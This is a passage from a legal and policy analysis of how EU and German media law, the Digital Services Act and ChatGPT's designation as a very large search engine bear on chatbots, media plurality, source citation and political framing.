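Unlike China, the EU has no rule that makes chatbot companies producers of online content, so whether they have the duties and protections of the press depends on definitions that lawmakers wrote for broadcasters and newspapers. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive coordinates national rules on television, video on demand and video-sharing platforms. The *European Media Freedom Act* (2024), most of which has applied since August 2025, also covers radio, podcasts and the press.

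### Three services and four conditions

Under the Act, a media service is an economic service whose principal purpose is to provide programmes or press publications to the general public, under the provider's editorial responsibility, in order to inform, entertain or educate. A separable section of a larger service can also qualify.

The Act defines a programme as a set of moving images or sounds that forms an individual item in a schedule or catalogue. A radio bulletin is therefore a programme under the Act but not under the Audiovisual Media Services Directive, which counts only moving images. For press publications, the Act uses the definition in the EU's 2019 copyright directive: a collection mainly of literary works of a journalistic nature, which forms an item within a regularly updated title.

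Editorial responsibility means effective control over both the selection and the organisation of the programmes or press publications, whether or not the provider is liable for them under national law. The Munich judges held Google liable for its AI Overviews as its own statements, but this does not settle whether a chatbot provider is a media service provider, because a company can be liable for a text without being one.

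Suppose Martin uses a general chatbot and a chatbot on his newspaper's website that answers questions from the paper's archive. Each morning he also gets a briefing, for which an AI company's software picks stories from dozens of news sites and summarises them without an editor.

| Condition | General chatbot | Newspaper's chatbot | Automated briefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal purpose | Probably not met | Met | Met |
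| Programme or press publication | Not met | Doubtful | Met if spoken, doubtful if written |
| General public | Doubtful | Doubtful | Met if everyone gets the same briefing |
| Editorial responsibility | Disputed | Clear for the articles, disputed for the replies | Disputed |

A general chatbot has difficulty meeting the principal purpose condition because the Act's preamble excludes services for which such content is merely incidental. Martin asks his chatbot about ibuprofen and his marriage as well as the election, and only a small share of the conversations that Zu examined had political content. A company could still be a media service provider for a separable section. In *New Media Online* (2015), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that short videos in a separate part of an Austrian newspaper's website could be an audiovisual media service. A daily briefing inside a chatbot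 app might be separable in the same way. Ordinary answers about the news are not separable, because they appear in the same chat as recipes.

A chatbot's reply is also not part of a schedule, catalogue or periodical, because it does not exist until somebody asks for it. A spoken briefing fits the definition of a programme much better, and the preamble expressly mentions podcasts. A written briefing may not qualify as a press publication, which must consist mainly of literary works. Under EU copyright law, a "work" must be its author's own intellectual creation, which lawyers generally take to require a human author. If software wrote every summary, the briefing may contain no literary works. The same text could then be a media service when a synthetic voice reads it aloud but not when Martin reads the written version himself, which lawmakers can hardly have intended.

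Whether a chatbot serves the general public is harder to decide. The preamble excludes private correspondence such as emails, and a chatbot company could argue that each reply also goes to one person. A regulator might answer that anybody can use the chatbot, and that a person who streams a film also watches alone. But any subscriber can choose the same film from the catalogue, whereas nobody else can select the reply Martin received.

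### Whether the company has effective control

The dispute over editorial responsibility matters most because it depends on what a chatbot company does. Companies choose the training text, the rewards and the system message, and they decide which sources rank highest in web retrieval. In the Council of the European Union's *Strenghtening of independent and pluralistic European media landscape* (2026), eleven governments, including those of France, Germany and Italy, argue that AI providers influence what users see through their algorithms, selection of training data and evaluation parameters. AI Forensics' *Governing AI Search* maps the many points between the model and the finished answer where moderation can happen.

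An editor-in-chief controls a newspaper by setting its editorial line and hiring people who follow it, without writing every sentence herself. By that comparison, a chatbot provider that can change every answer about hospitals by adding one instruction to a system message has more control than most editors.

The argument against control starts from how the Act treats platforms. According to the preamble, very large platforms generally play a key role in organising content, including through algorithms, without exercising editorial responsibility for it. If Facebook's ranking of posts is not an exercise of editorial responsibility, it is hard to see why a chatbot company's ranking of web pages should be. The Act also describes editorial decisions as ones that a provider takes regularly, as part of its day-to-day operation. Engineers choose training text months before anyone asks about a hospital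 plan, without any particular story in mind, and they cannot predict the reply.

The comparison with Facebook has a weakness, because Facebook ranks what other people wrote. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* points out that the EU's rules for intermediaries assume a provider is neutral towards other people's content and has no editorial responsibility, while a chatbot appears to create most of its output itself. That makes it harder to call the company an intermediary, but it doesn't make the company an editor, because a company can generate text automatically without controlling which subjects the text covers or what it says about them.

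A reasonable test would be how directly the company's choice concerns a particular subject. Rewarding a model for polite answers is too general to count. A fixed list of approved news sources comes closer. An instruction about how to describe a named party or a current war is an editorial decision in any ordinary sense. Under the preamble, a platform that exercises editorial control over one section can already be a media service provider for that section. On this test, the company behind the briefing probably has editorial responsibility if its staff choose the sources and set the running order, even though software writes the summaries.

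The newspaper's editors approved every article in the archive but not the way the model merges three articles into one reply, so the newspaper's chatbot is a harder case than it looks. *How Generative AI Redefines Personalization and Diversity in the Newsroom* (Yu, Chi and colleagues, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 media professionals in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. One journalist described adapting the same research on music and recovery from surgery by mentioning Taylor Swift to younger listeners and Metallica to older ones. The participants were willing to let AI change a story's form but wanted to keep authority over its meaning. They found this boundary hard to maintain in practice, since a shorter version can lose a qualification or some of the context.

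Yu and colleagues conclude that formal editorial responsibility does not necessarily ensure effective control. Their interviews covered a small and varied sample, so they can't show how common this is. But the conclusion is a problem for the legal definition, which requires effective control. If editors can lose control over articles they have approved, it is even harder for a newspaper to claim control over thousands of chatbot replies that no editor reads.

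### The duties of a media service

If a court treated the chatbot company as a media service provider, most of its new duties would concern disclosure. The company would have to publish its name and contact details, the owners who can influence its strategy, and its income from state advertising, including from governments outside the EU. News providers must also take the measures "they deem appropriate" to protect the independence of editorial decisions and disclose conflicts of interest.

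These duties could let Martin find out whether a government had paid the company for advertising, or whether the company had licensing deals with some of the newspapers cited in the hospital answer. But they don't require the answer to be accurate or balanced, and they let the company choose its own measures on independence.

The builder would be more interested in a right of reply, which lets a person respond in the same outlet to a false factual claim. The Audiovisual Media Services Directive requires this right, or an equivalent remedy, for people whose reputation a television programme has damaged with incorrect facts. Germany extends a right of reply to news websites. The builder would not have to prove carelessness or a lost contract to get a reply.

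The remedy works badly if the company posts the reply on its website, since only Martin saw the accusation and everyone else would be reading it for the first time. Unlike a newspaper, a chatbot company can search its records for the accounts that received the claim and show the builder's reply only to those users. No EU rule currently requires this, and the builder would still have to discover the accusation first.

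Media status could also affect mergers. The Act requires member states to have rules for assessing media mergers that could significantly affect pluralism and editorial independence. Those rules already apply when an AI company buys a newspaper, because the newspaper is a media service provider. A merger between two chatbot companies would be covered only if at least one of them was a media service provider or an online platform that gives access to media content. Of the effects of media status, this one bears most directly on public opinion, because it would let a media authority consider how many voters would get their answers from one company.

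### Protection from the state

The status also brings protections. Member states may not interfere in the editorial policies of media service providers or try to influence them. Except under strict conditions, they also may not search providers' offices to find journalistic sources, install spyware on their devices or force providers to reveal those sources.

The Act justifies these protections by the media's role as a "public watchdog". The European Court of Human Rights considers what people do as well as their profession, and accepted in *Magyar Helsinki Bizottság v. Hungary* (2016) that bloggers can also act as public watchdogs. The court expects journalists who want the strongest protection to act in good faith and try to provide accurate and reliable information. A chatbot company could argue that it informs more people than any newspaper, but it would struggle to show that it met this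 standard when its model produced an accusation that nobody at the company had considered.

Many scholars writing on AI and the media take the newsroom's perspective and see AI as something that could weaken it. Dutkiewicz and colleagues largely use "media" to mean traditional mass outlets. Zaccaroni's *Artificial Intelligence and Media Freedom* describes concerns that AI's growing role in creating and distributing content could reduce the media's autonomy and editorial independence. If that concern is right, giving AI companies the same legal protections as newsrooms would strengthen the companies that newsrooms already depend on.

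Media-service protections could also hinder regulators. If a media authority asked why the chatbot's answers about hospitals favoured one political party, the company could object that the state was interfering in its editorial policy. EU duties on the largest search engines to assess systemic risk would still apply, because the Media Freedom Act does not affect the Digital Services Act. National rules would be more open to challenge, because a country that restricts media providers in a way that could affect pluralism or editorial independence must justify the measure, keep it proportionate and allow an appeal.

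A company might also invoke the protection of confidential communications to withhold its conversation records from the builder or an injured user. The argument is weak because that protection exists for journalists and their sources, but it can still delay a lawsuit by months.

### Human review as a condition

Media providers have privileges on very large online platforms, subject to an express condition about AI. Before a platform removes or demotes a provider's content for breaking the platform's terms, it must give reasons and allow 24 hours for a reply. It must also prioritise the provider's complaints. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The European Media Freedom Act unpacked* (2024) calls this "preferential treatment" for curated media. The rule does not apply when the platform acts against illegal content or to reduce systemic risks.

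To claim the privilege, a provider must declare that it publishes its ownership details, is editorially independent of states and political parties, and follows binding or widely recognised editorial standards. It must also declare that it does not provide AI-generated content without "human review or editorial control". The platform may reject the declaration.

The condition excludes a general chatbot, since no staff could review billions of replies, and it probably excludes the automated briefing too. The declaration covers what the provider offers, not just what it posts on the platform, so even the newspaper may be unable to make it honestly if its own website has an unreviewed chatbot. The newspaper could argue that it exercises editorial control by limiting the chatbot to articles its editors have approved. That argument is plausible because the Act does not define editorial control,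 but an AI company with a list of approved sources could then argue much the same. Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum* identifies open questions here about liability, responsibility and the scope of fundamental rights.

Protection from the state does not depend on human review. An AI company that qualified as a media service provider could therefore lose the privileges on Instagram for lack of human review but keep its protection against government interference. Lawmakers could close this gap by requiring human review for both.

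The Media Freedom Act's platform rule binds only very large online platforms, and *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) explains that the European Commission has classified ChatGPT as a search engine. If ChatGPT stopped citing a newspaper, the Act would not require OpenAI to give the newspaper reasons or 24 hours to respond.

The AI Act uses almost the same condition to decide when AI-generated text must be labelled. Anyone who uses AI to generate text and publishes it to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated it. This duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. An AI draft about hospital funding that an editor checks and approves therefore needs no label, but the automated briefing does. The general chatbot's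 private replies are arguably not published, so the company's main duty to Martin is to make clear that he is talking to a machine. Companies that provide AI systems must also make generated content detectable as AI-generated, and the editorial exception does not release them from this duty. The amended Act gave them until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Politis' *Council Gives Final Approval to Simplified EU Artificial Intelligence Rules*.

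Yu and colleagues see the exception's reliance on human approval as its weakness. An editor can check every sentence in a draft and still not notice which sources the AI tool never showed the reporter. If the tool overlooked the nurses' union, an article on a hospital funding plan could be accurate and properly approved but omit a main objection. Labelling would not fix the omission, but the exception lets a newspaper present the article as ordinary journalism.

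### Germany's media intermediaries

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty, which the 16 German states have applied since 2020, includes a category between publisher and neutral carrier. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW, the media regulator of North Rhine-Westphalia, distinguishes media such as broadcasting and the online press from other services, including media platforms, user interfaces, video-sharing services and media intermediaries.

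A media intermediary gathers, selects and presents other people's journalism to the public without combining it into a single offering of its own. Search engines and social networks are the standard examples. An intermediary with at least a million monthly users in Germany must explain in plain language how it selects and presents content, how it weighs its main criteria and how its algorithms work.

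An intermediary also may not discriminate against journalistic services whose visibility it strongly influences. Discrimination means systematically departing from its published criteria without good reason, or using criteria that unfairly hinder particular services. The intermediary may still favour recent or popular articles if it says so. Normally only the affected news provider can complain, though regulators can act on their own in obvious cases.

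A chatbot with web retrieval fits part of this definition because it selects articles and presents them, at least through its links. But when it condenses ten articles into a paragraph, it arguably combines them into an offering of its own. The Munich judges' view that an overview is Google's own statement makes it harder to describe that paragraph as other people's journalism. A chatbot that answers only from its trained model doesn't present anyone's articles, so it almost certainly falls outside the category.

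Where the rules apply, they protect newspapers and broadcasters more than voters. A newspaper that Martin's chatbot never cites could demand to know why. The chatbot described one political party's plan through its critics' objections, but that party could complain only if the slant came from discrimination against particular news sources. Voters could at least read the published criteria.

Enforcement is also difficult. The Landesanstalt für Medien NRW asked lawmakers in its *Forderungskatalog Medienintermediäre* (2024) to require intermediaries to help establish the facts and to let regulators investigate on their own initiative, because it thought the ban on discrimination needed both. The joint body of the German media regulators, die medienanstalten (2026), accepts that EU law considerably limits national pluralism rules but does not displace them entirely. One limit is the country-of-origin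 principle, under which an online service mainly answers to the member state where it is based. In 2023 the Court of Justice held that Austria could not impose general duties on whole categories of online services based elsewhere in the EU. OpenAI and Google both run their European services from Ireland.

The regulators, die medienanstalten (2026), recommend several changes. They consider social networks' duty to ensure that chatbots are labelled too vague, and note that the treaty's merger control covers only private broadcasting. The Landesmedienanstalt Saarland's *KI im Mediensektor* (2026) describes chatbots and search engines converging, and warns of the constant temptation to accept AI content unchecked when the originals are hard to find online or behind paywalls. The regulators have also commissioned two studies of AI in search engines. Lewandowski's *Integration von KI-Anwendungen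 in Suchmaschinen und ihre Auswirkungen auf die Meinungsvielfalt* (2025) examines its effects on diversity of opinion, and Oster and Busch's *Integration von KI-Anwendungen in Suchmaschinen* (2026) examines its place in media law.

The states are also amending the treaty. Berlin's government presented the text in August 2026 (Senat von Berlin, *Neunter Staatsvertrag zur Änderung medienrechtlicher Staatsverträge*, 2026). An earlier draft would also have settled who supervises the AI Act's media-related rules, according to Staatskanzlei Rheinland-Pfalz (2025).

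### The review of the Audiovisual Media Services Directive

The EU could bring chatbots into media law by amending the Directive, which it last revised in 2018. The Commission planned to propose legislation in the third quarter of 2026, according to its *Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2025). Agence Europe's *European Commission launches consultation to assess impact of Audiovisual Media Services Directive* (2026) reports that the Commission opened a public consultation in February, with simpler advertising rules and fairer competition between old and new media among its priorities. On 23 November the responsible vice-president postponed the revision to the first quarter of 2027, according to Satellifacts' *Directive SMA* (2026). The Commission has therefore not yet proposed anything on chatbots, but several bodies have told it what they want.

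The basic problem, according to the think tank CERRE (2026), is that most of the Directive's rules bind providers with editorial responsibility, while more and more viewers reach media content through platforms that do not have it. The eleven governments would regulate influence instead, with specific rules for services that provide access to media or summaries of news and that affect public opinion. The main attraction of such a rule is that it could cover a chatbot without anyone having to decide whether a system prompt is an editorial decision.

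The governments also want binding rules on prominence, which would require services to make certain media easy to find. The Directive already lets member states ensure this for services of general interest, such as public broadcasters, typically on the home screens of smart televisions. The governments would extend prominence rules to search engines and possibly to AI services that control access to media content. In *The Media Board presents its suggestions for a revision of the AVMSD* (2026), the European Media Board, which brings together the national media regulators, calls for better visibility for services of general interest in "emerging AI-driven interfaces" and for new definitions that take account of hybrid services. But it would leave each country free to decide whether to have a prominence scheme.

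A television maker can comply by moving an icon, but it is less clear what a chatbot company should do. A rule could require the hospital answer to link to the public broadcaster or draw on its reporting, but the model would still write the summary and could still describe one party's plan in its critics' words. A rule governing the wording would be a framing duty, which the Directive does not currently impose even on broadcasters.

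Any change is also years away. The Commission proposed the last revision in May 2016, and member states had until September 2020 to put it into national law. At the same pace, rules proposed in early 2027 would bind chatbot companies from mid-2031.

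## ChatGPT as a very large search engine, and media plurality

The EU has regulated a chatbot as a source of information without waiting for new media rules. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, its law on online intermediaries. According to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as 'very large online search engine' in the EU*, it is the first generative AI service covered by the EU's strictest online safety rules. Those rules refer to media pluralism, the Act's term for plurality. Regulators can therefore ask about answers like the one Martin got on hospitals without first deciding whether OpenAI is a media company.

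### The threshold, the date and the definition

The strictest rules apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported an average of 159.1 million monthly users for ChatGPT's search feature over the six months to March 2026. It had reported 120.4 million the previous autumn, so the figure rose by almost a third. PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) places ChatGPT above Microsoft's Bing, with 119 million, and well below Google Search, with 364 million. It also notes that the companies supply these numbers themselves.

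The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives OpenAI four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027", to meet the additional duties. It does not name a day, and PPC Land's deadline of the end of December 2026 assumes that the four months began on the day of the announcement. Until the four months end, OpenAI has only the general duties that apply to every search engine in the EU.

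The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets users enter a query on any subject, searches in principle all websites, and returns results "in any format". A written paragraph can therefore be a search result, as Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) argued six months before the decision. The European Commission's two-sentence explanation was that ChatGPT responds to prompts, including by searching the web, so it is a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine.

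The word "intermediary" fits less well, since the Munich judges treated an AI Overview as Google's own statement. A court could accept both positions, because the Act's risk duties apply to a whole service, while a defamation claim concerns particular sentences. Stan argues that calling ChatGPT a platform would have shielded OpenAI from liability. That probably overstates the difference, because the hosting exemption would not cover text generated by OpenAI's own model.

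Under the Act, a platform stores its users' content and spreads it to the public, as Reddit does. *Between Search and Platform* (2026) proposes treating ChatGPT as a mixture of search engine and platform, partly because users can build custom versions of it. Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a very large online platform* reports the Commission's view that the Act could also cover a large AI model built into a service the Commission has already designated. In January 2026, the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X, a service it had already designated.

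### What OpenAI must do

Under Article 34 of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), OpenAI must first identify and analyse systemic risks, the society-wide dangers that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. It must carry out this risk assessment every year and before it launches a function likely to have a critical impact on those risks.

The Act lists the risks to consider: illegal content; harm to fundamental rights; harm to civic discourse, elections and public security; and harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The fundamental rights expressly include "the freedom and pluralism of the media", as quoted in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*. Martin's ibuprofen answer, his despair and the hospital answer all fit somewhere on the list, and the builder's reputation arguably fits under fundamental rights. But the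 Act is concerned with effects on society rather than with what happened to Martin. Article 54 lets users claim compensation for losses caused by a breach of the Act, so Martin would have to show that a missing assessment or safeguard led to his bleeding. The builder probably could not use Article 54, because he was not a user.

On media plurality, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect OpenAI's risk assessment to cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites sources, and how this affects publishers' visibility. OpenAI may cover the subject only briefly. Google's *DSA risk assessment* (2024) covered media pluralism in Google Search under one heading, together with freedom of opinion, freedom of expression and civic discourse.

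Companies must then mitigate the risks they find. The European Board for Digital Services' *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) explains that the measures must be reasonable, proportionate, effective and tailored to those risks, and that companies must consider their impact on freedom of expression and other rights. OpenAI might make links more visible, draw on more sources for election questions, or test whether answers about hospitals rely on one party's critics. The company chooses the measures, and the Commission can object that they are inadequate.

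An independent auditor must then check compliance at least once a year, at OpenAI's expense. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out how auditors work. Auditors can confirm that OpenAI assessed the risk to plurality and kept its promises, but nobody has agreed on how many independent sources an answer needs. The first companies the Commission designated took on these duties in August 2023 and published their assessments and audits in November 2024. At that pace, the public would see OpenAI's first assessment in spring 2028.

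Researchers can get access sooner. Those vetted by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks, and others can collect publicly accessible data. Vermeulen and Lemoine report that AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group that studies automated systems, is using the vetted route to investigate whether Google's AI Overviews harm plurality by taking clicks away from news sites. The route can be slow. By the end of 2025, Germany's regulator had received eight such applications, and the applicants had withdrawn six.

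Finally, OpenAI must keep a public repository of the advertisements it shows. ChatGPT began carrying them in Europe in August 2026, initially choosing them by conversation topic, general location and device type. The repository must include each advertisement's content, advertiser, dates, targeting and reach, and keep the entry for a year after the advertisement last appeared. A reporter could use it to find out who had paid to appear beside questions about hospitals, but not why ChatGPT's answer favoured one party's plan.

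The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. In May 2026 it fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million for failing to assess the risks of illegal products, about two years after designating it. The case shows that a poor risk assessment can lead to a large fine, but it concerned illegal products, which officials can buy and test. None of the fines that PPC Land lists concerns plurality.

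### Chat without a web search

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web, and the designation does not clearly cover those replies. Stan reads it as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its conversational functions. The Commission has divided services this way before. Vermeulen and Lemoine note that it designated Snapchat for its social networking but not its messaging, and in January 2026 it designated WhatsApp based on its public Channels feature.

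The argument for wider coverage relies on Article 34, which extends the assessment to the service's "related systems", and the Commission says it can investigate any related system. Chat and search share a model, an interface and a conversation history, so they are more closely connected than WhatsApp's Channels and its private messages. A narrow reading would also have an odd result. If Martin asked about hospitals and ChatGPT searched the web, OpenAI would have to consider the risk to plurality, but it could avoid that duty by letting the model answer from its training.

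The wider reading makes more sense for questions about news and politics. It is harder to defend for Martin's nightly conversations about his late wife, which have little to do with finding information. The Act's reference to mental well-being would help people like him only if "related systems" also covers those conversations. Il Sole 24 Ore lists this kind of uncertainty among the consequences of fitting a generative service into the Act, and no court has yet ruled on it.

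### Abiri's case for treating chatbots as digital media

In *Generative AI as Digital Media*, Abiri (2025) gives a theoretical reason for preferring this law. He argues that chatbots are the next stage of a development that began with search engines and social networks. All three use algorithms to decide what people see, depend on large amounts of data, belong mostly to a few global companies, and take over the gatekeeping that newspapers and broadcasters used to do.

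Chatbots and social networks share two problems. One is the "bypass effect", in which global companies displace the local editors and institutions that used to set the standards of public debate. Social networks mostly circulated material that traditional media had made, whereas chatbots write their own. The other is the echo chamber, where people mainly encounter views they already hold. A partisan social network struggles to attract users because people want to be where their friends are, but people can use a partisan chatbot whether or not their friends do. Abiri built one with OpenAI's tools, and it told him that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election.

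Abiri argues that regulation should aim for "trusted and trustworthy" intermediaries, an idea he takes from the legal scholar Jack Balkin. Companies are not trustworthy if they profit from holding people's attention and collecting their data, and they are unlikely to be trusted if they have no roots in the communities they serve. Abiri argues that the AI Act deals with neither problem. Even if it classed chatbots as high-risk systems, it would require better training data and more documentation but leave the business model unchanged. The cost of compliance might even make advertising more attractive to companies.

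He prefers the Digital Services Act because its duties grow with a service's audience, and because it requires transparency about moderation and recommendations, restricts manipulative design, and requires yearly assessments of harm to society. When he wrote, he thought it probably did not cover generative AI, so the designation has removed the main legal obstacle to his proposal. CMPF, a research centre on media pluralism, notes that the AI Act and the Digital Services Act both use the concept of systemic risk. The AI Act applies it to the most capable general-purpose models, while the Digital Services Act applies it to the services with the most users. Audience size is the better measure of influence on public opinion.

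The contrast between the two laws is still weaker than Abiri suggests. The Digital Services Act centres on risk assessment and mitigation, so his complaint that risk regulation only prevents measurable harm applies to it as well. It does not oblige OpenAI to earn anyone's trust or to give up advertising. His other proposals go further, giving chatbot companies a duty of loyalty to their users, similar to a doctor's, and involving local civil society in their governance.

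Private, personalised chats are also harder for outsiders to check. A local organisation can find and report a misleading post on a social network, but only Martin sees the reply about hospitals. The Act's right to publicly accessible data is therefore much less useful for ChatGPT than for Reddit. Researchers can open test accounts, but these lack Martin's months of history, which may affect his answers. Reading real conversations would show more, but it would let strangers read about his grief.

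A better solution would be for OpenAI to publish anonymous statistics, such as how often answers about an election cite each news outlet and how much this varies between users. The vetted researchers could check them. Local organisations could write the test questions, since they know which disputes matter in their country. This would preserve much of what Abiri wants from civil society without anybody moderating private conversations.

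His fear of one-person echo chambers also needs more evidence. He asked for a partisan chatbot and got one, but we can learn little from that about what ChatGPT tells people who make no such request. The opposite danger is just as plausible, because millions of people may receive similar answers based on the same few sources.

### News, sources and publishers' traffic

In available surveys, only a minority of people use chatbots for news. The Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* surveyed almost 100,000 people in 48 markets and found that 7% used AI chatbots for news each week, rising to 15% among people under 25. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 people and estimated that as many as 13% of eligible voters had used a chatbot for information relevant to their choice in the week before the 2024 general election. These figures are probably too low for 2026, given how fast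 ChatGPT's audience has grown.

The largest test of accuracy came from the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters, in 18 countries and 14 languages, assessed more than 3,000 answers to news questions from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. Sources were missing, misleading or wrong in 31%, and 20% had major errors of fact. Gemini did worst, with significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

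The broadcasters have an interest in the outcome because chatbots compete with them. The answers date from May and June 2025, and models have improved considerably since then, so the error rates are probably lower now. The sourcing problem matters for plurality even when the facts are right, because readers cannot weigh an outlet's perspective if the chatbot credits the wrong outlet.

Accurate answers can also come from a narrow range of outlets. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) analysed more than 366,000 citations in some 65,000 responses from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models. About 9% of the citations were to news sources, and these were heavily concentrated in a few outlets, with a marked liberal lean. The models rarely cited low-credibility outlets. The responses came from a site where people compare AI models, so the questions may differ from those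 ordinary users ask.

In early 2026 the Institute for Public Policy Research, a British think tank, put 100 news questions to four AI services. The Guardian, which has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, appeared in nearly six out of ten ChatGPT answers, while the Telegraph, the Sun and the Daily Mail each appeared in fewer than 4%. ChatGPT and Gemini did not cite the BBC, which blocks the software that collects pages for them. Free access to the Guardian's articles may matter as much as the licence, since the paper also appeared in about half of Gemini's answers, where the OpenAI deal played no part.

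AI answers also seem to reduce the traffic that pays for journalism. The Pew Research Center tracked the web browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits to Google pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1% of visits. Part of the gap may come from the kind of question that triggers a summary, since people looking up a simple fact have less reason to click.

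Verfassungsblog cites Reuters Institute research in which publishers expected search traffic to fall by 43% over three years, after a 33% drop in their traffic from Google worldwide. The 43% is a forecast by publishers worried about their industry, and AI is not the only possible cause of the 33% drop. The article also cites a finding by TollBit that people click through from chatbots 95.7% less often than from traditional search. TollBit helps publishers charge AI companies for access, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. Pew has nothing to sell to publishers, though, and its figures are consistent with TollBit's.

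### Ownership and merger rules

Lawmakers have traditionally protected plurality by limiting how much of the media one owner can control. German law presumes that a broadcaster has a dominant influence on opinion once its channels reach 30% of the television audience over a year. British ministers can intervene in a media merger that threatens plurality. The European Union's Media Freedom Act, formally *Regulation (EU) 2024/1083* (2024), requires merger assessments to consider the effect on public opinion and the diversity of media services, and whether the businesses could survive without the merger.

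Media merger rules have an advantage over the Digital Services Act because a regulator can apply them without judging a chatbot's answers. However, they do little about ChatGPT because they apply only when companies merge, and ChatGPT gained 159.1 million search users in the EU without OpenAI buying a newspaper or broadcaster. A licensing agreement between OpenAI and a publisher may affect which outlets users see, but it doesn't transfer ownership.

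An audience cap would also need a way to compare media. In 2006 Germany's media concentration commission tried to add newspaper readership to television viewing when it refused to approve the publisher Axel Springer's purchase of the broadcaster ProSiebenSat.1. A federal court eventually held the refusal unlawful. Chatbots would be even harder to include, because a minute spent on a recipe would count the same as a minute spent on a party's hospital plan unless somebody examined the conversations.

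Competition law may offer more. The EU's Digital Markets Act regulates the largest "gatekeeper" companies, and since July 2026 it has required Google to share search data with rivals. Search Engine Journal reports that chatbots with search functions can qualify for that data. Vermeulen and Lemoine think a gatekeeper designation for ChatGPT is no longer far-fetched, now that the Commission regards it as a search engine. Sharing data could help new chatbots compete with OpenAI's, though they might all draw on the same pages.

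### Whether competition makes regulation unnecessary

Zhang (2024) argues in *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* that competition between sources can deal with much of the danger from misinformation and bias. He notes that American regulators dropped several rules for broadcasters and networks once people had more sources to choose from, and warns that heavy rules tend to protect the largest companies, which can best afford them.

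Zhang describes two markets in which chatbots compete. In the first, they compete with each other. Users can switch very easily, and he counted more than ten rivals to ChatGPT in early 2024, so a company that neglects quality should lose customers. In the second, chatbots compete with newspapers, websites, television and search engines. Martin could check the hospital answer against any of them. Zhang cites evidence that most people relied on established news outlets during the pandemic, and that readers are sceptical of headlines they believe an AI wrote. He adds that not every user has to be critical, as long as enough are to keep the companies under pressure.

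The AI Security Institute's experiments give him some support. In trials with 2,858 participants, people who researched political issues with a chatbot improved their knowledge as much as people who searched the internet themselves. This is evidence against the claim that chatbots leave voters worse informed than search engines do.

Zhang's argument is weaker for slant than for error, because competition rewards only the qualities that users notice. A wrong date may embarrass Martin in front of a friend, but he is unlikely to discover that an answer left out the nurses' union. Zhang says that even careful users may not notice when a search engine's ranking gets worse, but he thinks a chatbot's quality is easier to judge. But a chatbot that searches the web and chooses its sources has the same hidden ranking. Yang found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news outlets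 significantly affected how satisfied users were with an answer.

The two markets are also less separate than Zhang's argument requires. Chatbots write their news answers from newspapers' reporting, so when a newspaper closes, they lose a source as well as a rival. Zhang concedes that a chatbot reproducing articles in full could deprive newspapers of revenue and harm the whole information market, and he accepts proportionate regulation in that case. Pew's figures suggest that summaries may do some of the same damage. It is also less certain now that users can easily switch chatbots, because one that remembers months of conversation is harder to leave.

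Zhang's own recommendations are closer to the EU's approach than his title suggests. He opposes licensing, outright bans on content and official control of training data, but he supports transparency and audits if regulators tailor them carefully. The designation consists largely of such duties. It is expensive: Verfassungsblog quotes estimates for a single large platform ranging from $150 million, by an industry research group, to €260 million a year. But the 45 million threshold exempts the small rivals his argument depends on, and published figures on sources would give users information they need to choose between chatbots.

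## Impartiality rules and how chatbots frame political questions

Plurality rules deal mainly with where a chatbot's information comes from, but a reply that draws on ten newspapers can still lead a reader towards one side. Suppose Martin asks a chatbot whether the government should close the emergency department at his local hospital and move its doctors to a larger one 18 miles away.

One version of the reply calls the plan a merger. It begins with the better survival rates for strokes and serious injuries at large departments, then mentions that the local department has struggled to hire doctors, and ends with the longer ambulance journeys the plan would cause. Another version calls the plan a closure. It begins with the longer journeys, mentions the hiring problem in passing, and ends with the survival rates. Both versions contain the same accurate facts, but the merger version would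 probably win the plan more supporters.

Framing is the choice of which facts to include, which to put first and what to call things. In 1981, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed that it can change people's decisions. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they described the more cautious programme as saving 200 people, 72% chose it, but only 22% did when they said that 400 would die under it.

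### Why neither answer breaks the law

Neither hospital reply defames anyone, because every fact in both is true. The health minister would have no claim even if the merger version made her look wise and the closure version made her look callous. The Munich judges held Google responsible for its overviews, but even they refused to ban an opinion that readers had inferred for themselves.

Product law requires an injury, and a changed opinion is not one. It also requires a standard that the product failed to meet. A court can call a brake defective because everybody agrees that a car should stop, but people disagree about political questions, so the court has no correct answer to measure a chatbot's reply against.

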